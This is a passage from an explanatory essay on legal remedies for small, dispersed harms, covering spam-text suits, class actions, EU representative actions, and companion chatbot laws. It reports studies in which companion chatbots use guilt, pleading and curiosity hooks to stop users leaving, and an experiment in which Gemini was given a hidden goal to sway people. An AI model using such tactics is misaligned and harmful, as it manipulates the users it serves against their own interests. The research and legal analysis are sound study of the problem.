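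The Seventh Circuit accepted that repeated spam texts are "undoubtedly a nuisance" (quoted in Burr & Forman's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Do Not Support TCPA Claim*) and left federal agencies free to act against them. American Legal Blogger's *Seventh Circuit Narrows Private TCPA Claims for Marketing Texts* (2026) reports that states are also passing stricter laws. Florida has such a law, and Manatt's *Eleventh Circuit Doubles Down on Drazen II, Applies It to FTSA* reports that the Eleventh Circuit has extended *Drazen* to it.

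### How class actions pay for themselves

In an American class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In most claims for damages, class members are included unless they opt out. The lawyers normally work for a share of whatever they recover, so the rational apathy that stops individual victims from suing over small losses matters much less.

GoDaddy's proposed settlement offered each person $35 in cash or a $150 voucher from a $35 million fund. The trial judge awarded the lawyers $7 million of that fund. Paying $35 to all 1.26 million people would have cost $44 million, so the parties presumably expected many of them not to ask for cash. The whole fund was less than 6% of the $630 million that one violation per person would have cost at the statutory rate.

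FTC staff studied 149 consumer class actions in 2019 and found that, where people had to file a claim, the median claim rate was 9%. Weighted by the number of people notified, the average was 4%. If 4% of GoDaddy's class had each claimed $35, they would have received about $1.8 million in total, a quarter of the lawyers' fee.

Claimants can do better if a case reaches a verdict. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, a jury awarded $400 for each of 51,119 calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry. The judge tripled the award to about $61 million because the violations were wilful, and an appeals court upheld it in 2019.

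### Arbitration clauses

Many companies avoid class actions through their terms of service. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class waiver requires each customer to bring a claim alone.

The leading case is *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in which Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T for charging them $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. California's courts often refused to enforce class-action waivers in cases about small sums, but the Supreme Court held, five to four, that federal arbitration law overrides that rule. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced a waiver even though proving an individual claim would have cost more than the claim was worth.

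Under AT&T's arbitration clause, a customer who won more in arbitration than the company had last offered would get at least $7,500 and double their lawyer's fees. The Concepcions might well have done better that way than in a class action. But AT&T could pay $30 to each person who complained and keep the money from everyone else, so a remedy that is generous to each claimant can still leave almost all of the total harm uncompensated.

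Few people use arbitration for small sums. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) examined six consumer finance markets in 2015 and found about 25 arbitration disputes a year in which consumers claimed $1,000 or less. In 2017 it banned class waivers in many financial contracts, but Congress repealed the ban within months.

Some law firms have responded to arbitration clauses by filing thousands of individual claims at once, since the company usually has to pay a fee for each. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 demands. This tactic works best where lawyers can find clients cheaply and each claim is worth a fair amount. Arbitration clauses are less of an obstacle in spam cases, because someone who gets a text from a stranger has no contract with the sender, whereas app users have usually accepted the company's terms.

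### Europe has no minimum harm and no fixed sum

European law also requires consent for most marketing texts, but it sets no fixed amount that recipients can claim for a violation. To get compensation, they usually have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and prove damage.

In case C-300/21 (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation only if it caused damage, but that national courts cannot require the damage to reach a minimum degree of seriousness. Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings. It linked one man to a party he found offensive, and he claimed 1,000 euros for his upset and loss of confidence, although the company had not passed the guess on to anyone.

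This is close to the American position after *TransUnion* and *Drazen*, in that the harm must be real but can be small. The results can still differ. In January 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim for 500 euros over a single unwanted advertising email because the recipient had not shown that it caused him any damage. Under the TCPA, by contrast, Congress has already decided that an unlawful automated text is a harm.

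In November 2024 the same German court was more receptive to a claim over data that strangers had harvested from Facebook. It accepted that merely losing control of personal data can count as damage, and suggested that 100 euros might be suitable compensation. About six million people in Germany were affected, so the total would be around 600 million euros if they all claimed that amount.

### Representative actions

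The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, is meant to make claims like these practical. Every member state must let approved bodies, mainly consumer organisations, sue companies that break certain EU laws, including the GDPR, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. An organisation that asks a court to stop a practice does not have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss. It can also seek compensation, but only if consumers suffered a loss that the underlying law recognises.

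Each country decides whether its consumers must opt in to a claim for money or are included automatically. Germany chose an opt-in system, while the Netherlands generally includes Dutch residents unless they opt out. The choice matters a great deal when losses are small. In a 2007 British case about overpriced football shirts, only about 130 people signed up for the chance to get £20 each, though the sellers must have overcharged hundreds of thousands of people.

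Britain has since allowed opt-out claims for breaches of competition law, but this solves only part of the problem. In 2024 a train company agreed to pay up to £25 million to passengers who had allegedly paid for parts of journeys that their travelcards already covered. Passengers claimed £216,485, less than 1% of the maximum.

### Taking the profit instead

German lawyers call losses of this kind *Streuschäden*, or scattered losses. Since 2004, Section 10 of Germany's unfair competition act has let consumer and business associations sue to make a company surrender the profit it made at the expense of many customers through certain unlawful practices, including unwanted advertising calls and messages. Because the claim is based on the company's gain, the associations do not have to find the victims, and the court does not have to value the recipients' time.

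The German claim for unlawful profits seems well suited to small harms spread across many people, but associations have rarely used it successfully. An association that wins gets none of the money, which goes to the federal treasury, and one that loses has to pay the costs. Until 2023 the association also had to prove that the company had broken the law intentionally; gross negligence is now enough. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice refused to let an association bring such a claim with a commercial funder who would take a share of the proceeds.

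Surrendering profits is also a weak deterrent on its own. A company with a one in five chance of being caught still profits on average if it only has to give back what it earned.

### When the total outgrows the harm

Fixed damages have the opposite problem, because they can encourage lawsuits over little or no harm. Akin Gump's *11th Circuit Holds That Single Unwanted Text Message Does Not Confer Standing*, a law firm's note on *Salcedo*, criticizes class actions that seek huge totals over a single text. A few people have made a business of suing under the TCPA. One Pennsylvania woman bought at least 35 mobile phones to receive unlawful calls and sue over them. A court dismissed her case in 2016, reasoning that someone who wants the calls is not injured by them.

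Judges have begun to limit the totals. In *Golan v. FreeEats.com* (2019), a company made about 3.2 million recorded calls in a week to promote a film. At $500 a call, it owed $1.6 billion. The trial judge cut this to $10 a call, or $32 million, and the Eighth Circuit agreed that the full amount would be unconstitutionally disproportionate. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that a total can be unconstitutional even if $500 for one call is not, and told a lower court to consider whether a $925 million award against ViSalus, a marketing company, was too large to be constitutional.

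The usual reply is that the damages are meant to deter, and that most recipients never sue. If only one recipient in 15,000 collected $500, the company in the earlier example would pay roughly the value of the time its million texts took from people. This is a good defence of $500 in small claims court, but a much weaker one in a class action, which can collect for everyone at once. A smaller sum such as the $10 in *Golan* makes more sense there, and would still be about 300 times the value of five seconds of a recipient's time.

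The threat of damages also does not deter everyone, and illegal calls are still very common. A fraudster calling from abroad under a false number has very little reason to worry about damages of $500 a message, unlike a company such as GoDaddy, which has a known address and money in the bank.

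## AI companions that prolong conversations, judged under each law

A companion chatbot's reply to "goodnight" takes no longer to read than a spam text, but it comes from a service the user chose, so the rules on unwanted messages don't protect them. The goodnight tactic in the earlier example was hypothetical, but real apps do much the same thing, and researchers have measured how much extra time users spend as a result.

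### How apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular apps. For each app, they had a language model, GPT-4o, play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, repeated this 200 times, and classified the replies by hand. On PolyBuzz, 59% of the replies used guilt or some other emotional pressure to keep the user talking. The figure was 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced none, so a companion app can evidently work without such replies.

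The researchers' overall figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, and with all six apps it would be 31%. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, though the share rose above half in some of the longest ones. The people who talk to a chatbot most are therefore probably the most likely to encounter the tactic.

In about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it pleaded that it needed the user, demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. In about 13%, it described physically holding the user back.

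The researchers tested whether such replies work by asking 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a bot called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. On average, they stayed for 16 seconds after the friendly goodbye, 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and between 42 and 63 seconds after the other four replies. The paper's claim that manipulation increased engagement "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages; the time participants stayed rose about sixfold at most.

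Curiosity and anger helped to explain why people went on chatting, but expected enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening when the chatbot "grabbed" them by the arm. This is good evidence that people would rather have kept some of the extra minutes, which anyone relying on a law that counts lost time would need to show.

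In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people saw a short exchange with an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the chatbot pleaded that it needed the user, and 74 after it pretended to grab the user's arm. After the curiosity hook it was 43, about the same as after the neutral reply. Competition may therefore discourage the clumsiest tactics but not the curiosity hook, which is the most effective.

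Users who notice the manipulation have some protection, because curiosity is then less likely to keep them in the conversation, according to *The Prompt* (2026), a Harvard Business School AI Institute summary of the same research. But people often miss it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked 34 participants to compare manipulative and neutral chatbot answers in eleven scenarios. Participants readily noticed tactics such as invasions of privacy, but often overlooked flattery and politeness or treated them as normal, and a few preferred the manipulative answers.

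The farewell experiments are limited because the participants were paid adults who had one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who gets the same hook every night might learn to ignore it, or might become attached to the chatbot and stay longer.

Still, the results give a rough check on the earlier example, in which each user lost 5 minutes a week. The manipulative replies kept users between 26 and 82 seconds longer than the friendly goodbye did, so it would take between four and twelve such replies a week to lose 5 minutes. Someone who says goodnight every evening could plausibly lose that much to an app that always uses a strong hook, but would lose less to an app that uses one a third of the time.

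### Average users and heavy users

Companions can take up people's time at bedtime, but they also have other effects, some of them good. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness. That research measured the average effect of chatting for 15 minutes a day for a week, so it can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night.

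In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day. Those who chose to spend more time on it reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. The heavy use may not have caused this, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. ChatGPT is also not mainly a companion app. Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025) reports that faculty at Harvard's business and law schools are also concerned about dependence and want regulators to look more closely at wellness apps.

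These findings can all be true, since a companion might make the typical user slightly less lonely and a small group much more dependent. A regulator studying dependence would have to look at the heaviest users separately.

El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

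In the best-known lawsuit over an AI companion, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.ai, killed himself in 2024. According to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*, a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

### The same app under four laws

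Suppose the app with 20 million users serves adults in both the EU and the United States. When a user says "goodnight", its chatbot replies with a curiosity hook. The company's tests show that this adds 5 minutes a week, and there is no evidence of anything worse.

| Law | Probably met | Doubtful or missing | Fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI system in use in the EU | Manipulative technique and material distortion are doubtful; significant harm is missing | Evidence that the tactic is likely to cause dependence or illness |
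| FTC Act, Section 5 (unfairness) | Benefits do not outweigh the harm | Whether lost time alone is a substantial injury; whether users could reasonably avoid it | A court ruling that unwanted time counts, with company data showing that users regret it |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Likely effect on the average consumer | Whether staying in a chat is a transactional decision; whether the hook is misleading, aggressive or careless | Proof that the chatbot's promise was false |
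| Digital Services Act | Nothing clearly | Whether the app is an online platform; it has too few users for the strictest duties | The same chatbot inside a very large platform |

The farewell experiments help a regulator show under the AI Act that the hook exploits curiosity and good manners. The company could answer that people can resist it, since participants left in under two minutes on average. It is also unclear how a regulator should judge the distortion, because a sixfold increase in time sounds substantial but 82 seconds does not.

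The case fails anyway for lack of significant harm. Even if authorities may add up small harms across users, the Commission's guidelines do not list lost time as a harm, and Denmark's more generous approach still requires noticeable harm to each person.

In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time but thinks it unlikely to prevent the damage a chatbot can do over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. That seems right as a point about evidence, because a regulator would have to connect a user's decline with hundreds of chats, none of which looks alarming, and the company holds the records.

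An American unfairness case would be closer. A plain "goodnight" would cost the company almost nothing, and users would keep everything else they like about the app. The FTC should therefore win on the question of benefits if it weighs only those of the disputed practice, as the judge did in the Amazon case over children's purchases. The experiments also give the FTC an answer to the objection that users enjoyed the extra time.

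The findings are less helpful to the FTC on whether users could have avoided the harm, because participants had a prominent "End Conversation" button and stayed. The FTC could reply that people can't protect themselves against a tactic they take for ordinary conversation. It would still be asking a court to accept lost time as an injury in its own right, which courts have not done in any of the leading cases.

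The FTC might have a stronger case alleging deception, which requires no injury, but it is hard to say what would make the hook false. Usually there is no secret behind it, and if the user asks what the "one more thing" is, the model makes something up. A companion that claims to have taken a selfie that day is more plainly misleading. The company would argue that users know they are role-playing, so a court would have to decide what a reasonable user believes.

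The consumer directive is the most promising of the four laws. A regulator would not need to show a loss or count the victims, and comparing similar people with and without a feature designed to prolong conversations would provide almost exactly the evidence the directive requires. The Commission already regards continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, though a court might disagree.

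Whoever brings the case must still show that the reply was misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional diligence. A chatbot that begs "please don't leave, I need you" may well put undue pressure on someone. The curiosity hook looks more like a television cliffhanger, which a judge may not want to ban. The strongest case would therefore be against a pleading chatbot, although pleading kept people in the conversation for less than half as long as the hook did.

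The Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces probably does not apply to a private chat with a company's own bot. The ban covers online platforms, which the Act defines as services that spread their users' content to the public. An app on which users publish characters for others to talk to might count as a platform. A pleading or deceptive message sent when a user tries to leave could then breach the ban, unless consumer law already covers it.

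With 20 million users, the app is in any case far too small for the duty to assess systemic risks to apply. If Meta put the same chatbot inside Instagram, it would have to consider the chatbot's effects on users' well-being, which could include the effects of the goodnight message.

### If one user in a thousand becomes dependent

Now suppose that the tactic leaves one user in a thousand, or 20,000 people, seriously dependent, meaning that they can't cut down and their sleep, work or relationships suffer. If each of them spends eight more hours a week with the chatbot, the total time lost rises by less than a tenth, from 87 million to 95 million hours a year. But the answer under the AI Act may be completely different.

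A companion app that makes people emotionally dependent is one of the Commission's examples of a banned practice. That dependence would count as the missing harm, so the dispute would be about causation. Many of the 20,000 were probably lonely before they installed the app, and the company would say that it had attracted dependent people rather than made people dependent. The Commission's "plausible" link would be fairly easy to show, but Denmark's stricter causation test would be much harder to satisfy.

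An ordinary experiment is too small to show whether the hook makes one user in a thousand dependent. About 200 people saw each reply in De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment, and at that rate a group of 200 would most likely include nobody who became dependent. The company could find out by withholding the hook from a million users for a year. If the rate were one in a thousand, about a thousand fewer of them would become dependent. A company that never ran such a test could truthfully tell a regulator that it had no evidence of dependence.

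The FTC would also have a stronger case. In *International Harvester*, 12 injuries among 1.3 million tractors were enough to count as substantial injury, and one user in a thousand is about a hundred times that rate. Dependence is harder to prove than a burn, and the FTC is wary of purely emotional harm, but serious loss of sleep is a risk to health. The argument that users could simply have closed the app would also be less convincing when they are dependent on it.

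The result under European consumer law would hardly change, because the 20,000 are not average consumers and are not clearly a vulnerable group under the Directive. The app would still be too small for the systemic-risk rules to apply, but a company running a very large platform would have to assess and reduce the risk of dependence on this scale.

### If the app charges 3 euros a month

In another version, nobody becomes dependent, but the chatbot finishes what it was going to say only if the user pays 3 euros a month. If one user in ten agrees, two million people each pay 36 euros a year, for a total of 72 million euros. Each pays a little less than the 43 euros at which the opening example valued a year of lost time.

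Charging the user removes the main doubt under the consumer directive, because a decision to pay is certainly a transactional decision. A regulator would still have to show that the message that prompted the payment was misleading, aggressive or careless, but charging for a secret the chatbot doesn't have could well meet that test.

The size of the loss would no longer be a problem for the FTC either, since Orkin took even less from each customer in a year. The company's best defense would be consent, because these users saw the charge and accepted it, unlike Orkin's customers and the parents in the Apple case. The FTC would have to argue that people who pay because of a manipulative message are injured even though they knew the price. If the company hid the renewal terms or made cancelling difficult, the FTC could avoid that argument by using ROSCA, the statute on online subscriptions.

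Under the AI Act, the charge makes the dispute over adding up losses central. Financial loss is a recognised kind of harm, but 36 euros a year is not significant for most people. The ban does not cover the app if at least one person must suffer significant harm, but the combined 72 million euros looks like a strong case if many victims can make up for small losses. A Danish regulator would also ask whether 3 euros a month inconveniences anyone, and for many users it would not. The charge does not change the number of users, so the systemic-risk duties would still not apply.

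### Measuring manipulation that does no serious harm

Regulators who want to act before anyone becomes dependent need a way to measure milder manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind developed. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the UK and India, using the model Gemini 3 Pro. Each participant gave an opinion on a question about public policy, finance or health, discussed the question with the model and then gave an opinion again. The researchers also asked participants to act on their final view, in one task by committing money.

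The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of pushing people towards one side. In one version they also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards that favoured one side instead of talking to the model.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever an AI system tries to bypass a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the person acts against their own interests. On this view, a manipulative message meant to keep a user talking harms them slightly even if they ignore it.

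The researchers deliberately looked for outcomes that fall short of the AI Act's "significant harm". They did so because seriously harming people in an experiment would be unethical, and because low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm across society. They treat small effects in the laboratory as a sign of that wider risk, but they do not try to calculate the total harm.

The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour by amounts that varied with the subject and the country. How often it used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. A regulator who counts manipulative phrases in a company's chat logs could therefore misjudge which product influences people most. The curiosity hook, for example, made up only about 16% of the manipulative replies in the farewell audit but kept people in the conversation longest.

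The method would need changes to work on AI companions. It measures opinions and choices, not attachment or time spent, and most of the conversations were probably short, since the minimum was five exchanges. It also can't fully separate manipulation from good arguments, so the researchers call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy".

### Rules written for companions

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit their effects on children. It also asked how they "monetize user engagement", which bears on why a company might design a chatbot to keep users talking after they say goodnight. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so it did not need evidence of harm and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

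The FTC has since opened a broader investigation into AI companies, but it seems to be about other risks. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026 but did not say whether it had found any violations.

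American states have moved faster. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states that passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, all requiring reminders that the user is talking to an AI. These reminders are unlikely to do much about manipulative replies to a user's goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues told their participants that Jessie was an AI companion, and the replies still kept them talking. Krook cites evidence that such labels can even increase people's trust in a chatbot.

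Some states also regulate how companions keep people talking. The main laws differ in what they require and in who has to prove harm.

| Law | Starts | Rule on prolonged use | Is proof of harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human | Not for the attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Reminder every three hours for known minors to take a break | Yes, for a user's own claim |
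| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | No manipulative engagement techniques with minors | Not to show a breach; yes, for a private claim |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | No guilt or simulated distress when a minor wants to leave | Not to show a breach; yes, for a private claim |
| Colorado, HB 1263 | January 2027 | No points or rewards that encourage minors to engage | Not to show a breach |
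| New York, Article 48 | January 2027 | No emotional appeals or flattery with minors | Not for the attorney general |
| California, SB 1119 | July 2027 | Default time limits for children | Not for prosecutors; yes, for a child's own claim |

The two earliest laws are mainly about disclosure and suicide prevention. New York's first law requires companies to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to a crisis service (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025). Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, considers California's SB 243 more limited than the Oregon and Washington laws. Under SB 243, users who suffer harm can claim at least $1,000 per violation (Olshan, *Looking ahead to 2026*). However, a goodnight hook does not violate it, and most five-minute delays will fall between reminders that come every three hours.

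California has since gone further for children. By default, SB 1119 limits a child to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day and turns off push notifications, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Only a parent can change these defaults. Like the limits in Meta's settlement with the states, they do little for a child who stays five minutes longer than planned.

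SB 1119 also requires companies to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. A child can sue only after suffering "actual harm", according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), but public prosecutors can also enforce the law.

The Washington and Oregon laws come closest to banning the tactics in the farewell study. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against techniques that include simulating loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to end a conversation, discouraging breaks, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. The last item would cover many versions of the 3-euro charge if the user were a child. No one has to show that the technique harmed the child or even kept them talking.

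Private claims are harder under the Washington law because a breach counts as an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection act, which lets individuals sue only if they have suffered an injury to their business or property. A teenager who is left tired but has spent nothing would struggle to meet that requirement.

Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is easier to sue under, because a claimant can show either a loss of money or property or an "other injury in fact". Anyone who can show one may claim $1,000 for each violation, even if the actual damage is smaller. If every banned reply is a separate violation, a teenager who got one each night for 30 nights could claim $30,000. Oregon's courts would have to decide whether losing a few minutes counts as an injury. The federal judges who allowed claims over a single unwanted text might think it does.

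Oregon's ban, however, does not cover appeals to curiosity. When a minor wants to leave, the chatbot must not simulate distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" does none of these, although it kept adults in the conversation longer than any other reply in the experiment. Washington's list also omits curiosity, but it gives examples of a broader category, manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, so a regulator could argue that the category includes such appeals.

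Colorado's law targets rewards and requires reasonable measures against statements that simulate emotional dependence, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026). Some parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots opposed the bill. Two of them called it a "false sense of safety" and argued that it would let technology companies regulate themselves.

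New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, is the broadest on how a chatbot talks. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* reports that it bans twelve kinds of feature for minors, including emotional appeals, flattery and unprompted emotional questions. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law does not define "emotional appeals" or "flattery", and in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Gluck asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. This is a problem for companies, since a chatbot that praises a child's drawing may be flattering them. It is less of a problem for goodnight messages, because a company can always choose a plain "goodnight".

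The bans on manipulative engagement in these state laws protect minors, so they do not cover the adults in the app example. New York's second law partly covers them because, El Cronista reports, a company must apply the law's rules to any user it has not confirmed to be an adult. The app would have to give a 30-year-old the plain "goodnight" until she proved her age, after which it could lawfully try to prolong the conversation.

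## How the total harm is estimated

The state laws on companion chatbots let an authority act against a manipulative goodbye without measuring what anyone lost. In most other cases, someone needs an estimate of the total harm. Legislators want to know whether a problem deserves a new law, the FTC has to compare injuries with benefits, and a judge setting a penalty may ask how much damage the company did.

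An estimate of aggregate harm combines four figures:

total harm = people exposed × share affected × loss per person affected − benefits to users

The company knows how many people saw a tactic, and outsiders can often make a reasonable estimate from published user numbers. The share of those people whose behaviour the tactic changed is much harder to find, and a mistake in that share can outweigh every other error in the calculation.

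### What people would have done anyway

We cannot know whether a tactic changed someone's behaviour, because we cannot see what the same person would have done without it. Sales records count everyone who signed up for a service, including people who wanted it. Complaints come only from people who noticed something wrong.

An experiment avoids this problem by showing the tactic to one randomly chosen group and a neutral design to another. If the groups are large, any sizeable difference in their behaviour is probably due to the tactic.

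In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested the effect of dark patterns on nearly 2,000 American adults. After a survey about privacy, they told participants they had been signed up for a fictitious identity theft protection plan, which would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The page recommended accepting, and anyone who wanted to refuse had to click "Other options" and then choose a statement that they did not want to protect their data. A third group saw a more aggressive version, which also made people who refused sit through timed screens about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded question.

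In the neutral group 11.3% accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% in the mild group and 41.9% in the aggressive group. The mild version therefore changed the decisions of about 14.5% of the people who saw it, and the aggressive version about 30.6%. A regulator would overcount the victims by including everyone in the aggressive group who accepted, because roughly a quarter of them would have accepted anyway, and nobody can tell which.

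Charging $8.99 a month instead of $2.99 made no significant difference to how likely people were to accept the plan, so a company using these designs could triple each person's loss without losing many sign-ups. The aggressive version made people angry, while the mild one did not. The mild version may do more damage in the long run, since a company can keep using it without driving customers away.

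That setting was artificial, and nobody paid anything. For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) used a browser extension to randomly vary the cookie banners people saw on real websites during their ordinary browsing. Hiding an option behind an extra click changed people's choices considerably, but purely visual tricks had less effect. That fits a second experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, in which obstruction, hidden information and trick questions worked well, but "must act now" messages did not work at all. The number of websites that use dark patterns is a poor guide to harm, because some of the patterns hardly work.

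Effects also tend to be smaller outside academic research. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published experiments on "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented) with 126 trials run by two organisations that design nudges for governments. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the published experiments and 1.4 points in the government trials. Most of the gap arose because journals are more likely to publish striking results.

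The effects of dark patterns may not shrink as much, because a company can test hundreds of versions of a page and keep the most profitable one. Still, a design that sways 30% of people in a study might sway only 3% of a company's customers. In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments on manipulation, the effects varied by subject and country, which is another reason not to apply a percentage from one setting to another.

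### Subscriptions that people forgot

With subscriptions, the loss also depends on how long people keep paying. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) estimated this using a large payment card network's records for ten popular services. When a bank replaces a subscriber's card, the subscriber has to enter the new details to keep the service, and so has to decide whether it is still worth the money. The replacement date usually has little to do with how much the subscriber likes the service, so it works rather like random assignment.

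Cancellations jumped in the months when subscribers' payment cards changed. From the size of the jump, the economists estimated how many people were paying for services they would have dropped if they had thought about it. Inattention raised the sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with what they would have earned if all subscribers had been attentive. This means that inattention accounted for between about an eighth and about two-thirds of the revenue.

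These figures could overstate the harm. Some people may let a subscription they like lapse because they can't be bothered to find their new card. Sellers might also raise prices if they could no longer count on forgetful customers, and attentive customers would then pay more.

The study also does not show that the ten companies tricked anyone, because people can forget even a subscription that takes one click to cancel. To estimate the harm from a cancellation process like Amazon's "Iliad", a researcher would need to compare people who faced it with similar people who had a simple cancel button.

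### Time that people wish they had not spent

Lost time is harder to measure, because people who scroll for an hour may have wanted to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song looked for a gap between how much people used their phones and how much they wanted to use them. About 2,000 American Android users installed an app that recorded their screen time. Some, chosen at random, could use the app to set themselves daily limits. Others received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over about three weeks.

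People with the limits used Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and similar apps 22 minutes a day less, or 16%, although nobody paid them to cut back. Someone with perfect self-control would not need the limits. People who were paid to cut back reduced their use by much more, and their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

The economists put these results into a model of habit and temptation and concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 45 minutes a day for the people in the study.

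The 31% is a share of the time spent, not of the users, so it already combines the share of people affected with how much time each of them loses. It doesn't isolate the effect of any design, because a feed with no autoplay or infinite scroll would still tempt some users to stay longer than they intended. Only a comparison between people with and without a particular feature could show how much of the 31% that feature causes. The figure may also not be typical, because the participants had volunteered for a study of screen time and took part in the unusual spring of 2020.

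More recent evidence suggests that a break from Facebook or Instagram helps the average person only a little. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied more than 35,000 people before the 2020 American election. Some deactivated one of the two apps for six weeks, and the rest did so for one week. The longer break improved scores on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd.

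This result is consistent with the 31%, because deactivating an app removes the time people enjoy as well as the time they regret, and the two effects partly cancel out. But it weakens the assumption that each unwanted minute does much damage to the typical user's mental health.

### The price of an hour

Free time has no market price, so economists usually estimate its value from wages or incomes. The US Department of Transportation values an hour saved on a local personal journey at half of the median household's hourly income. The FTC has used 82% of the average wage. In 2024 it estimated that its rule on hidden fees for event tickets and short-term lodging would save consumers up to 53 million hours a year searching for the full price. It valued this time at more than $11 billion over a decade, a little over $20 an hour after discounting for later years. Although the FTC put a dollar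 value on lost time when it made this rule, it has not won a leading unfairness case on lost time alone.

Valuing lost time at 82% of the average wage instead of 50% raises the estimated harm by nearly two-thirds. Wages are also hard to apply to children and pensioners, most of whom have none. Using one average wage for everyone, instead of each person's own wage, avoids counting wasted time as less harmful when the person is poor.

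Lost attention is harder to price, because people can lose it without losing any time. *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification* (Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert, 2015) found that notifications made people worse at a demanding task even if they did not look at their phones. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people who were interrupted felt more stress and frustration but finished their work sooner than others, so measuring only time would make the interruptions look like a benefit.

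Advertising puts a kind of price on attention. If an app earns 60 euros a year in advertising from someone who uses it for an hour a day, it sells that person's attention for about 16 cents an hour. But that is the value to the advertiser. The user may have lost far more, for instance by looking at a phone instead of listening to a friend.

### Subtracting what users enjoyed

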